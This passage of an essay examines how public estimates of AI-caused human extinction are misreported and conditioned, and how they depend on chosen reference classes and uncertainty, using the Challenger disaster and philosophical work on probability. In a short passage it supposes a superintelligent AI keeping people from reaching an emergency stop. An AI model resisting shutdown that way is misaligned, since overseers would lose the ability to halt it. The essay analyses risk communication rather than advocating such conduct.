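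The journalists had some excuse, because Amodei was answering a question about p(doom), and Axios reports that he objected to the term without correcting what it referred to. But he had described something much wider in October 2023, when he gave a range of 10% to 25%. According to Obsolete, that range was for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". It included people or states misusing the models, AI provoking conflict between them, and society failing to cope. Nobody but Amodei knows how much of the 25% he assigns to extinction. If extinction made up a third of that, its probability would be about 8%.

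Hubinger's figure was also altered when it was reported. Maxwell's headline drops the "more than", which turns a minimum into an estimate. Her opening sentence adds "without proper safeguards", a phrase that is not in Hubinger's post. A reader would gather that the 10% applies only if nobody takes precautions, but Hubinger attached no such condition and said in the same post that Anthropic was trying its best.

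The period also changed. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), has no time limit. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in its text but "within the decade" in the line above, which some people will take to mean before 2030. 凤凰网 got the period right in September but credited the figure to Coxon.

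Shendruk's slip from ten years to "by 2030" shows how much the period can matter. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 1% a year and about 4% over the first four years. A 10% chance over four years would mean 23% over ten years at the same yearly rate. So the misquotation more than doubles the risk. The true gap is probably wider, because Hubinger considers existing models low-risk and presumably expects most of the danger later in the ten years.

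Hinton's figure has a similar problem. In August Royle gave the period for Hinton's 10% to 20% as three decades, in September Hinton was talking about ten years or less, and in October 凤凰网 reported the same 10% to 20% for the coming decades. Someone following the headlines would have noticed no change, even though, at a constant rate, 10% over ten years means three times the annual risk of 10% over thirty.

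### What the condition does to the number

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) separate two probabilities that people give for extinction. The first is unconditional and usually covers this century. The second is conditional on the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.

Multiplying a conditional probability by the chance that its condition comes true gives the overall risk from that route. Suppose a speaker thinks that superintelligence, if anyone builds it, has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and that there is a 50% chance of someone building it in the period. The risk from superintelligence is then 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, or 15%. The total risk also includes other routes. If less capable AI had a 4% chance of killing everyone in a world without superintelligence, that would add 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.02, for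 a total of 17%.

Whether a probability is conditional matters to consent because people with very different opinions can report the same overall figure. One person might be certain that superintelligence is coming and think it has a 15% chance of killing everyone. Another might think it has only a 20% chance of arriving but a 75% chance of killing everyone if it does. Both would report a 15% risk of extinction from superintelligence. But if a company asked for permission to build it, the relevant figure would be the risk if it is built, which is 15% for the first person and 75% for the second.

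Figures can also look further apart than they are. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave a p(doom) of 50% on the condition that someone creates superintelligence. That is five times Hubinger's 10%, but if Irving thought superintelligence had a one in five chance of arriving early enough to do its damage within the decade, his overall figure for the decade would also be 10%.

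A forecast also depends on what governments and the public do, and this condition matters most to a person deciding whether to consent. According to Fortune, Hinton thinks an AI takeover is more likely if the world keeps approaching AI with a profit-driven mindset. Suppose a speaker puts the risk at 20% if companies build AI as they now plan and at 2% under strict regulation, and considers the two futures equally likely. Her overall forecast is 11%. A voter choosing between those futures needs the two separate figures, because the 11% averages over the choice the voter is trying to make.

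A low figure can depend on such an assumption too. The software engineer behind the website 15.ai put the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1%, reasoning that humanity will always find ways to intervene. If readers found this reassuring and stopped asking anyone to intervene, they would undermine the reason for the estimate.

### A limit of 2%

Someone who knows the event, the period and the condition still has to decide how much risk is too much. In 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept before calling for a halt to AI development. His own was 2%. His reason, as Häggström summarises it, was that humanity faces many other threats even without advanced AI, and that the hope of AI saving people from them is worth a 2% risk.

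Häggström says only that his own limit for acceptable risk is far below the double-digit risk he believes people now face. He warns against applying any such limit to each release separately, because if 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

If every release has an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*. The total risk is about 18% after ten releases, passes 50% at the 35th, and reaches 87% after 100. With several companies each releasing more than one model a year, 35 releases would not take long. To keep the total risk over those 35 releases down to 2%, the risk from each would have to stay below about 0.06%, or roughly one in 1,700.

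Real releases are not independent. If one model turns out to be harmless, that is some evidence that a slightly different successor will be too, so the cumulative risk would grow more slowly than calculated. It could also grow faster, because later models are more capable. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows why a person who agrees to "a 2% risk" needs to know whether she is agreeing to it once or for each release.

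Aaronson did not make this mistake, because his limit applied to AI development as a whole. But in October 2026 he put his p(doom) at 5% to 50%. If he meant extinction, even 5% is more than double the limit he had set three years earlier, so either he has raised that limit or, by his own standard, the risk is now a reason to stop.

Growiec and Prettner use economics to ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner, acting for all of humanity, would accept in exchange for faster growth. With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if some risk remained. The result can reverse if extra wealth can improve people's lives without limit, because the gains can then outweigh extinction. So people who agree on the probability can still disagree about whether to accept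 the risk.

Aaronson's reason for accepting any risk from AI depends on a comparison with the risk of extinction without it, which nobody in the table estimated. Hassabis came closest when he told Fridman that he would be "really worried for humanity" if nothing like AI were on the way, and mentioned climate change, ageing and resources. These are good reasons to want what AI might provide, but weaker reasons to think that people would go extinct without it.

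The realistic alternative may also be a delay. Suppose dangers unrelated to AI have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and advanced AI would remove them. Waiting ten years would add about one percentage point of risk. The delay would lower the total risk if researchers could use the time to cut the risk from AI from 10% to 5%, but raise it if they could only cut it to 9.5%. Someone who has heard only "10%" cannot tell these situations apart, just as Mrs Montgomery could not weigh up a vaginal birth without hearing about the caesarean. A person asked to consent to the risk from AI therefore needs at least two probabilities, one for going ahead and one for the best available alternative.

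### Loose numbers and vague words

Despite these faults, even a loosely defined number usually rules out more than the words people use instead. Lila Ibrahim, another Google DeepMind executive, told Royle that the risk is "not zero" and that saying more would be guessing. Her caution is understandable, but almost everything carries a non-zero risk. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. Hassabis's "probably non-negligible" is stronger, though it leaves open whether a one in a million chance is negligible. Häggström calculates that, with eight billion lives at stake, that chance would mean 8,000 expected deaths.

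People also disagree about what more definite phrases mean. In 1951 the CIA's analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers often interpreted terms such as "very unlikely" in the reports of the United Nations' climate panel differently from the panel's official definitions, even when they had those definitions in front of them.

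A number can tell listeners more than a vague phrase, as Hinton's statements show. His phrase "not inconceivable" was compatible with almost any estimate. When he told the BBC in 2026 that 10% seemed reasonable and that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, listeners learned that he rejected a view many people hold.

Hinton has since weakened this defence. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's figure was based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied in the Guardian interview that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. If so, his 10% to 20% is closer to the phrase "a serious risk" than to a forecast, and it should not be used in calculations.

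Hubinger's figure is easier to defend because he named an event and a period. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 1% disagrees with him, and the two could argue about why. It is much harder to tell who disagrees with Amodei's 25%, because he has not said what would count as things going really, really badly.

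## The past cases a figure is compared with

Two people can agree on the event and the period and still give very different probabilities, because they compare AI with different things. One may say 10% because they are thinking of what happened to other species when humans arrived, while the other may say 0.1% because they are thinking of inventions that people once feared and then got used to. Anyone who hears only the percentages cannot tell that the two disagree about which comparison to use.

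A reference class is a set of past cases in which someone counts how often an outcome occurred to estimate its probability in a new case. Every case belongs to many such classes, and the outcome's frequency can differ between them.

### One patient, four risks

Suppose a smoker is about to have a knee operation and asks how likely she is to get an infection. Her hospital has done 1,000 of these operations, and 50 patients got infections (5%). Her surgeon did 200 of them, and 4 patients got infections (2%). Forty of the hospital's patients smoked, and 6 of those got infections (15%). Her surgeon has operated on three smokers, and none of them got an infection.

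All four frequencies are correct, and she belongs to all four classes. She can learn almost nothing from the surgeon's three smokers, although they resemble her most, and nearly all of the hospital's 1,000 patients were non-smokers. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the reference class problem.

An insurer can tolerate the reference class problem because it needs to be right about its customers on average, not about each one. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, but that statistics alone cannot solve it for a single case. The patient faces a single case, and so does humanity, because it can go extinct only once.

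The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem arises on every main account of what a probability is. On his argument, it applies even to the AI figures, which are credences that nobody claims to have reached by counting. If a probability is a frequency, someone has to say among which cases. If it is a physical tendency, someone has to say which features of the situation produce it, such as the surgeon, the ward or the patient's lungs. If it is a share of equally possible outcomes, someone has to decide how to divide them up.

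Hájek sees two possibilities for a credence. If a person's credences only have to be consistent with one another, then 0.1% and 90% are equally acceptable, and hearing one of them gives the patient no guidance. If a credence also has to fit the evidence, for instance by matching known frequencies, then someone has to choose the frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on this argument and concludes that the real task is to work out which objective facts should constrain a credence.

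Hájek responded by treating conditional probabilities as basic. There is a chance of infection for a smoker and another for this surgeon's patients, but no unconditional number that is "the risk". This seems right, though the patient still has to decide which probability to act on. She can at least try if she knows what each one is conditional on.

### The Space Shuttle

Estimates of the same machine's risk can differ a thousandfold depending on which past cases it is compared with. In January 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, compared NASA estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew. They ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Feynman noted that at 1 in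 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

*Challenger* broke up because one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets failed. The launch range's safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. These included the first few flights of new designs, when engineers are still finding mistakes. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. He thought special care over parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so the risk per flight was double the risk for a single rocket.

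| Past cases | Chance of losing a flight | Losses to expect in 135 flights | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solid-fuel rockets | About 8% | About 11 | The boosters fail as often as rockets in general, new designs included |
| Mature solid-fuel rockets | About 4% | About 5 | Engineers have already fixed the early mistakes |
| Mature rockets built with special care | Just under 2% | Fewer than 3 | The extra care works |
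| Management's figure for the Shuttle | 0.001% | About 0.001 | Rockets that carry people are far safer than other rockets |

NASA officials rejected the comparison with earlier rockets because those had carried no crew. They wrote that the probability of success on a manned vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials also appealed to the history of manned spaceflight, but NASA had flown only a few dozen crewed missions, and it would take about 300,000 flights without a loss to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 100,000.

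The Shuttle's own record was no more helpful. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the first 24 flights had a 79% chance of all returning safely. If it was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, the chance was almost 100%. So the 24 successes were only slight evidence for management's figure over the engineers'.

Damage to the boosters was better evidence about the next flight than the number of flights that had come home. On earlier flights, hot gas had eaten into the rubber seals between the boosters' sections. The gas had gone only a third as deep as it would need to go for a seal to fail, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The designers did not intend the beam to crack at all, so the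 crack shows that they have misunderstood something, and the next one may go further.

Estimates for the Shuttle's main engines varied just as widely. Engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Management again gave 1 in 100,000. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times. A mission took about 500 seconds, so this was equivalent to 500 missions for a single engine, with a failure rate of about 1 in 31. But 13 of the 16 failures came in the first half of the running time, and the second half alone gives 3 in 250, or about 1 in 83. Feynman supposed that engineers had fixed many of the known faults and that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise, which gave him 1 in 500. These last three figures come from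 the same test record but depend on different judgements about which failures are relevant to the next flight.

By 2011 NASA had flown the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about one loss in 68 flights. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 had been right for every flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. Two losses are too few to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 50, and NASA altered the Shuttle after 1986, so the flights did not all test the same design. But only the engineers' figure was of the right order of magnitude.

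The engineers' success should not make anyone too confident about choosing a class of past cases. The boosters caused one loss in 135 flights, fewer than any of the comparisons with other rockets implied. *Columbia* broke up in 2003 because foam from the external fuel tank had damaged its wing, and Feynman had noted in 1986 that nobody had studied the tank as closely as the boosters and engines.

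Feynman thought the worst consequence of the low figure was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly in the Shuttle as though it were as safe as an airliner. He thought astronauts, like test pilots, should know their risks, and that McAuliffe was closer to knowing the true danger than NASA's management would have people believe. A person deciding whether to board might have learned more from the words "like a test flight" than from any of the percentages.

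### The argument that AI extinction has no class

NASA's engineers could at least compare a rocket with other rockets. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nothing stands in that relation to extinction by AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so to reasonable people who disagree.
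2. If the justification is a probability, it has to rest on past cases, on a theory, or on the forecaster's judgement.
3. No past cases are similar enough to extinction by AI.
4. No tested theory can take their place.
5. Judgement with neither cases nor theory behind it is guesswork, and track records cannot show whose guesses are good.
6. So probabilities of extinction by AI cannot justify government policy.

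To support premise 3, they list the classes of past cases that forecasters have tried: the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. They object that none of these bears on whether anyone can build superintelligence or whether people would lose control of it. They admit that no event has a uniquely correct class, so AI differs from other cases only in degree. Gold draws a similar contrast with epidemiologists during the COVID pandemic, who could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Even the epidemiologists had to choose which outbreaks to use, and comparisons with influenza led to different forecasts than comparisons with SARS.

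For premise 4, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes gives exact odds of catching a thief. He can do so because he has worked out that the thief is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and everything else about the thief's behaviour is predictable. AI researchers have no comparable basis for calculating odds. Some have tried to predict how much computing power an AI would need to match a person by assuming it must do as many calculations as a human brain. But even a correct answer would only help to show when such an AI might arrive, not whether anyone could control it.

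### What a good track record can prove

Premise 5 is the hardest to accept, because some people are better at forecasting than others. But skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a mathematical reason for distrusting track records, arguing that the usual scoring methods barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate very small risks.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true chance of one in a million and a forecaster says 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. The event almost certainly won't happen, in which case the forecast scores 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. A sensible forecast of 70% for something that then happens scores 0.3 squared, or 0.09, which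 is 900 times as much. The effect of the exaggeration is too small to notice among the ordinary variation in scores.

To measure the effect, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. Each predicts a separate set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, even for a one in a million chance. F is therefore the better forecaster. Under the Brier score, each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G. Under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, each would need about a hundred million.

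These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. If F and G predicted the same events, most of the luck would affect both scores alike and cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. So an organiser could catch people exaggerating small risks, but not with an ordinary forecasting contest.

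The thought experiment also concerns a forecaster who says 1%, whereas Hubinger said more than 10%. Habitual exaggeration on that scale would soon become obvious. If someone gave a 10% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters and none of them happened, either the forecasts were too high or something with a probability of about 0.5% had occurred. But someone could be perfectly calibrated about coups and bridge collapses and still be badly wrong about AI. For figures as large as Hubinger's, the difference in subject between past forecasts and AI is therefore a much better reason to distrust a track record than the difficulty of scoring it.

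Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score can push forecasts upwards. Someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who is unsure whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% therefore has a reason to give the higher figure. This may have affected forecasting competitions, but it cannot explain a probability posted on X that nobody will score.

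They also claimed in 2024 that forecasting specialists deserve more trust than AI experts, to the extent that anyone should trust these figures at all. But Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. That is a reason to listen to insiders about how soon superintelligence might arrive, but much weaker evidence that they know how likely it is to kill everyone. That risk depends on whether people can control superintelligence, and no one's forecasts about that have been tested yet.

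AI forecasters have the same limitation. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers do not yet know how much this performance drops on other kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which AI models estimate the chances of catastrophe. Harford reports that these models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at under 5%.

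The same dashboard covers much smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths, and Harford suggests that we might learn something about the larger risks from these because we can observe them. Astronomers extrapolate from small asteroids to big ones in the same way, but big asteroids are dangerous for the same reason as small ones. An AI disaster that killed a thousand people might come from a criminal misusing a model, while extinction might come from a model nobody could control, and we would learn little about the second kind of disaster by counting the first. Smaller incidents are more informative when they share a cause with the disaster people fear, as the worn seals on the Shuttle did.

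### Forecasting without a good class

Defenders of forecasting reply that many serious risks have no good set of past cases to compare them with, and that people estimate them anyway. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but governments still have to judge whether a crisis is likely to lead to their use again. A probability also lets observers follow how opinion changes as news arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. Over the same weeks, some commentators wrote that Russia would not invade.

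This is a good defence of forecasting as an activity, but it gives less support to a single figure. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by AI at 10% and another at 1%. Both then learn of an incident they consider three times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. The first should move to 25% and the second to about 3%. An observer learns that the news was bad, but their estimates are still far apart because they started by comparing AI with different past cases. Someone deciding whether to accept the risk needs to know roughly how high it is, not just that it has risen.

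For events that look unique, Philip Tetlock advises trying several classes of past cases, some broad and some narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of Greece leaving the euro, which no country had done by 2015. A forecaster could treat it as one of many failed negotiations, as a country withdrawing from an international agreement, or, more narrowly still, as a forced change of currency. Comparing the resulting estimates shows how much the choice of class matters.

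For AI, different classes of past cases give very different probabilities, and even a single class can. One such class is past technologies, none of which has caused human extinction. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace gives an event that has happened 0 times in *n* trials a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening next time. Someone who counts 20 major technologies gets 1 in 22, or 4.5%, while someone who counts 1,000 gets about 0.1%. Nobody knows whether electricity counts as one technology or fifty. The number of extinctions would also be zero however dangerous technologies are, since people can only count in a world where no technology has killed everyone. Tetlock's method is still worth using because it shows how fragile the probability is, but it does not provide a better one.

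People can also reason from arguments instead of frequencies. Gowers describes the debate about extinction as a series of layers, with the arguments that first occur to people at the bottom, then the standard rejoinders, then the rejoinders to those. In January 2025 his main argument against the risk was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us all. One common rejoinder is that a chess program will defend its queen whether or not it wants anything. Gowers now thinks his objections at the time mostly belonged to the bottom layer, and he hopes people who dismiss the risk for such reasons will see that there are answers to them.

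Feynman's reasoning about the seals deserved more weight than a frequency. The managers could inspect it, whereas they could only have disagreed with a bare 1 in 100. But engineers could cut a seal in a laboratory and see when it failed. Nobody can run the equivalent test on superintelligence, and after reading through several layers of argument, Gowers still says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. His arguments give reasons why extinction might happen, but a reader cannot use them to determine whether the chance is 1% or 30%.

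### Forcing people and informing them

Even if the numbers are guesses, that doesn't mean the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in 2024 that governments should reject restrictions on AI development because they thought restrictions would likely increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented that if no one can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader agreed that policies should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also do so if the risk is high.

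The objection is good. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer it in a footnote, where they say that people who want to limit others' freedom bear the burden of proof. This explains why a government might need strong evidence before it acts, but it gives no reason to believe that inaction is safe.

Two years later, their emphasis is different in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI a transformative technology, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, which would limit how quickly it has effects. They want many defences against its risks, alignment being only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. To get early warning, they also plan to test repeatedly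 whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Such tests measure one of the things the odds of extinction depend on, though not the odds themselves, and anyone can see the results.

Someone asked to consent to a risk doesn't need proof to refuse. Suppose a driver offers a woman a lift, and she has a bad feeling about him that she can't explain. A court could not take away his licence because of that feeling, but she can turn down the lift without owing him proof, because he is the one proposing to expose her to a risk. If her friend had the same feeling about him, she would want to know.

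A probability can be too unreliable to justify a government closing a laboratory and still be worth hearing for someone deciding whether to accept what the laboratory does. Narayanan and Kapoor say they object only to using such forecasts in public policy, and that the forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They ask forecasters only to explain the process and evidence behind their figures, not to stop publishing them.

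The distinction is harder to maintain if people can refuse the risk only by voting, as in Häggström's proposal for democratic consent. A voter may have private reasons for wanting AI development to stop, but the resulting law would bind companies and customers who disagree, and the government would have to justify it to them. Premise 1 then applies to the law but not to the voter, who can reasonably ask for information that would not stand up in court.

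Even so, a guess worth hearing may not be reliable. If the woman's friend says only "10%", she can't tell whether the friend saw him drinking or just dislikes his car, and the number deserves very different weight in each case.

### What a hidden comparison costs

Someone asked to accept a 10% risk of extinction will probably imagine something familiar, which may not be what the speaker has in mind.

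If the speaker is thinking of new species displacing old ones, the risk comes from sharing the world with something more capable. Humans wiped out many animal species without hating them, by hunting them or taking the land they needed. On this comparison, 10% may even seem low. A critic can answer that people design AI and train it to be helpful, which the animals did not do with humans.

The risk looks much smaller when AI is compared with past technologies. Early aircraft and boilers killed many people, and engineers made them safer by studying the accidents. Someone who starts from this history and still arrives at 10% must think AI is very different from earlier technologies, and a listener would want to know why. One possible reason is that nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone.

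Industrial accidents give a different picture. Catastrophes are rare, warnings often come first, and people elsewhere survive to respond. The 1984 gas leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, for example, killed thousands of people but harmed only the area the gas reached. The comparison is doubtful for a disaster that could kill everyone.

Without a comparison, people may not know whether a probability is high. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that description only for a figure about a thousand times smaller.

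Each comparison also calls for different precautions, so a listener would need to know which one the speaker had in mind even if the percentage were exactly right. Harford tells of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about what form it would take. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not have foreseen laptops. Similarly, a listener who pictures an industrial accident might accept the risk from AI provided there are inspectors and an emergency stop. If the speaker was picturing a more capable species, the listener has agreed to rely on a switch that the AI may be able to stop anyone from reaching.

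## Uncertainty about the probability itself

Even if Hubinger had named the event, the period and the past cases he was thinking of, a listener might still want to know how sure he was of the 10%. Many people who work with probabilities would reply that this question is confused.

An astronomer adds an error bar to a star's measured distance because the star has a true distance that the measurement may miss. A credence has no true value to miss in this way, because it expresses how likely something seems to a person after she has considered all her doubts, including doubts about her own reasoning. Suppose one urn holds 5 red balls in 100, another holds 15 in 100, and a coin toss decides which urn someone will draw from. The chance of a red ball is 10%, which already accounts for the doubt about the urn, so adding "plus or minus 5%" would count that doubt twice.

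This is correct for a single bet on a single draw, where the gambler needs only the 10%. It would also be correct for consent if people had to accept or refuse the risk from AI today, without learning more first. But a society can ask for more research before it agrees to superintelligence, just as a patient can ask for a scan before she agrees to an operation. Whether the research is worth waiting for depends on how uncertain the 10% is, which the figure alone doesn't show.

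### Two people who say 10%

Ana and Ben both think there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. Ana has considered several theories of how it would behave, and every one of them implies a 10% risk. Ben has two theories. On the first, today's training methods would also work on superintelligence, and the risk is 0.5%. On the second, they would fail without anyone noticing, and the risk is 48%. He gives the first theory an 80% chance of being right and the second a 20% chance, so his overall figure is

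0.80 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 48% = 0.4% + 9.6% = 10%.

Suppose a year's research would show which of Ben's theories is right, and the company would go ahead only if the first theory was right. By Ben's estimates, there is an 80% chance that the project goes ahead and, if it does, a 0.5% chance that it kills everyone. Waiting therefore cuts the risk from 10% to 0.4%. With eight billion people alive, expected deaths fall from 800 million to 32 million. Ana would gain nothing from waiting, because her estimate would still be 10% after the year.

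If a company asked for permission, Ben would have a strong reason to say "not yet", while Ana would have to decide whether 10% was acceptable. A voter who trusts one of them but has heard only the percentage cannot tell whether to ask for a delay.

Philosophers call a credence resilient if new evidence would hardly change it. Ana's is resilient, but Ben's is certain to change, since in a year he will say either 0.5% or 48%. In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction between which conclusion the evidence supports and how much evidence there is. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and nobody has tossed a second coin, which could have any bias. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads three times in a row, the general form of Laplace's rule raises the chance to 80% for the second coin but only to just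 over 50% for the first.

There may be no research that would settle the matter as neatly as Ben's. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would move their estimates the most. They expected one of the best to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the groups.

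That finding weakens the case for a short delay, at least if the delay would produce only evidence of this kind, but not the case for telling people how resilient a figure is. If a speaker can't think of any research that would change her mind, she can say so, and her listeners would then know that there was no point in waiting for her to learn more.

Forecasters can already report some of this. For the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the dashboard of AI forecasters described in the previous section, the Forecasting Research Institute asks each AI model how its estimates would change if, six months later, the best AI systems were more capable than expected. In September 2026, the models' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47%. When the models assumed a result at the 75th percentile of what they expected, the estimate rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%.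 This measures resilience to only one kind of news, but the public has heard even less about the resilience of any figure from company staff.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Ben can at least describe his theories and weigh them. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next item will be more toothpaste seems arbitrary. An imprecise probability replaces the single number with a set of numbers or an interval, such as 10% to 80%.

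James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, defended imprecise probabilities in the same year. He compares a person's opinions to a committee's. Each member has exact probabilities compatible with the evidence, and the person is committed only to what all the members agree on.

Joyce argues that an exact probability can imply far more knowledge than a person has. Suppose someone knows only that a coin could have any bias, and she treats every bias as equally likely. She then has to believe that the chance of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is exactly 17 in 101, very slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a die. Knowing nothing about the coin hardly seems to justify such a specific belief.

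Elga's reply uses two bets on the stranger's bag. Bet A costs a passer-by $10 if the next thing out of the bag is toothpaste and pays her $15 if it isn't. Bet B pays her $15 if it is toothpaste and costs her $10 if it isn't. The stranger offers her A and, a moment later, B, and she knows in advance that she will be offered both. If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever comes out, so she would be foolish to turn both down.

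But if her probability is the whole interval from 10% to 80%, she seems free to refuse both bets. Bet A loses her $5 on average if the probability is 80%, and bet B loses her $7.50 on average if it is 10%. Neither bet is worth taking across the whole interval, so the usual rules for imprecise probabilities let her refuse each one. Someone with a single probability can't make this mistake, because A is worth taking at any probability below 60% and B at any probability above 40%.

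Defenders of intervals can answer that she should judge the bets as a pair. Elga objects that once she has refused A, B has the same payoffs it would have had if A had never been offered. It's odd if refusing A can oblige her to take B. Judging the bets as a pair still seems reasonable for a person who can plan ahead, but the dispute continues.

Even if Elga is right that rational people should act on one number, it doesn't follow that they should disclose only that number. Ben's credence is exactly 10%, but his listeners would still want to know the risk under each of his two theories, 0.5% and 48%, and the weights he gives them, because they may weigh the theories differently. Someone who thought the theories equally likely would get a risk of about 24%, while someone who gave the dangerous one only a 5% chance would get about 3%. Neither could work this out from the 10% alone.

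A range alone doesn't solve the problem either, because it can mean different things. Amodei's 10% to 25%, Hinton's 10% to 20% and Aaronson's 5% to 50% could each be an interval of the kind Joyce defends, or show how far the speaker expects to change his mind, or how the risk differs between good and bad government policies. Ben thinks the risk is either 0.5% or 48%, depending on which theory is right, and that nobody who knew which was right would say 10%. If he gave his range as 0.5% to 48%, listeners would probably assume that the truth lay somewhere in the middle.

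Very wide ranges can also make it impossible to learn from evidence. Suppose some evidence is three times as likely if the world is heading for extinction as if it isn't. It would move a range of 1% to 50% to about 3% to 75%, but no evidence would change a range of 0% to 100%, like the one Hinton laughingly gave CBS in 2023.

A vague probability is still not a good reason to ignore a risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the *Challenger* launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. People who manage risks often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities based on experts' judgement. If doing nothing is one of the options, they can't avoid choosing by waiting for better numbers.

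### When the argument behind a figure fails

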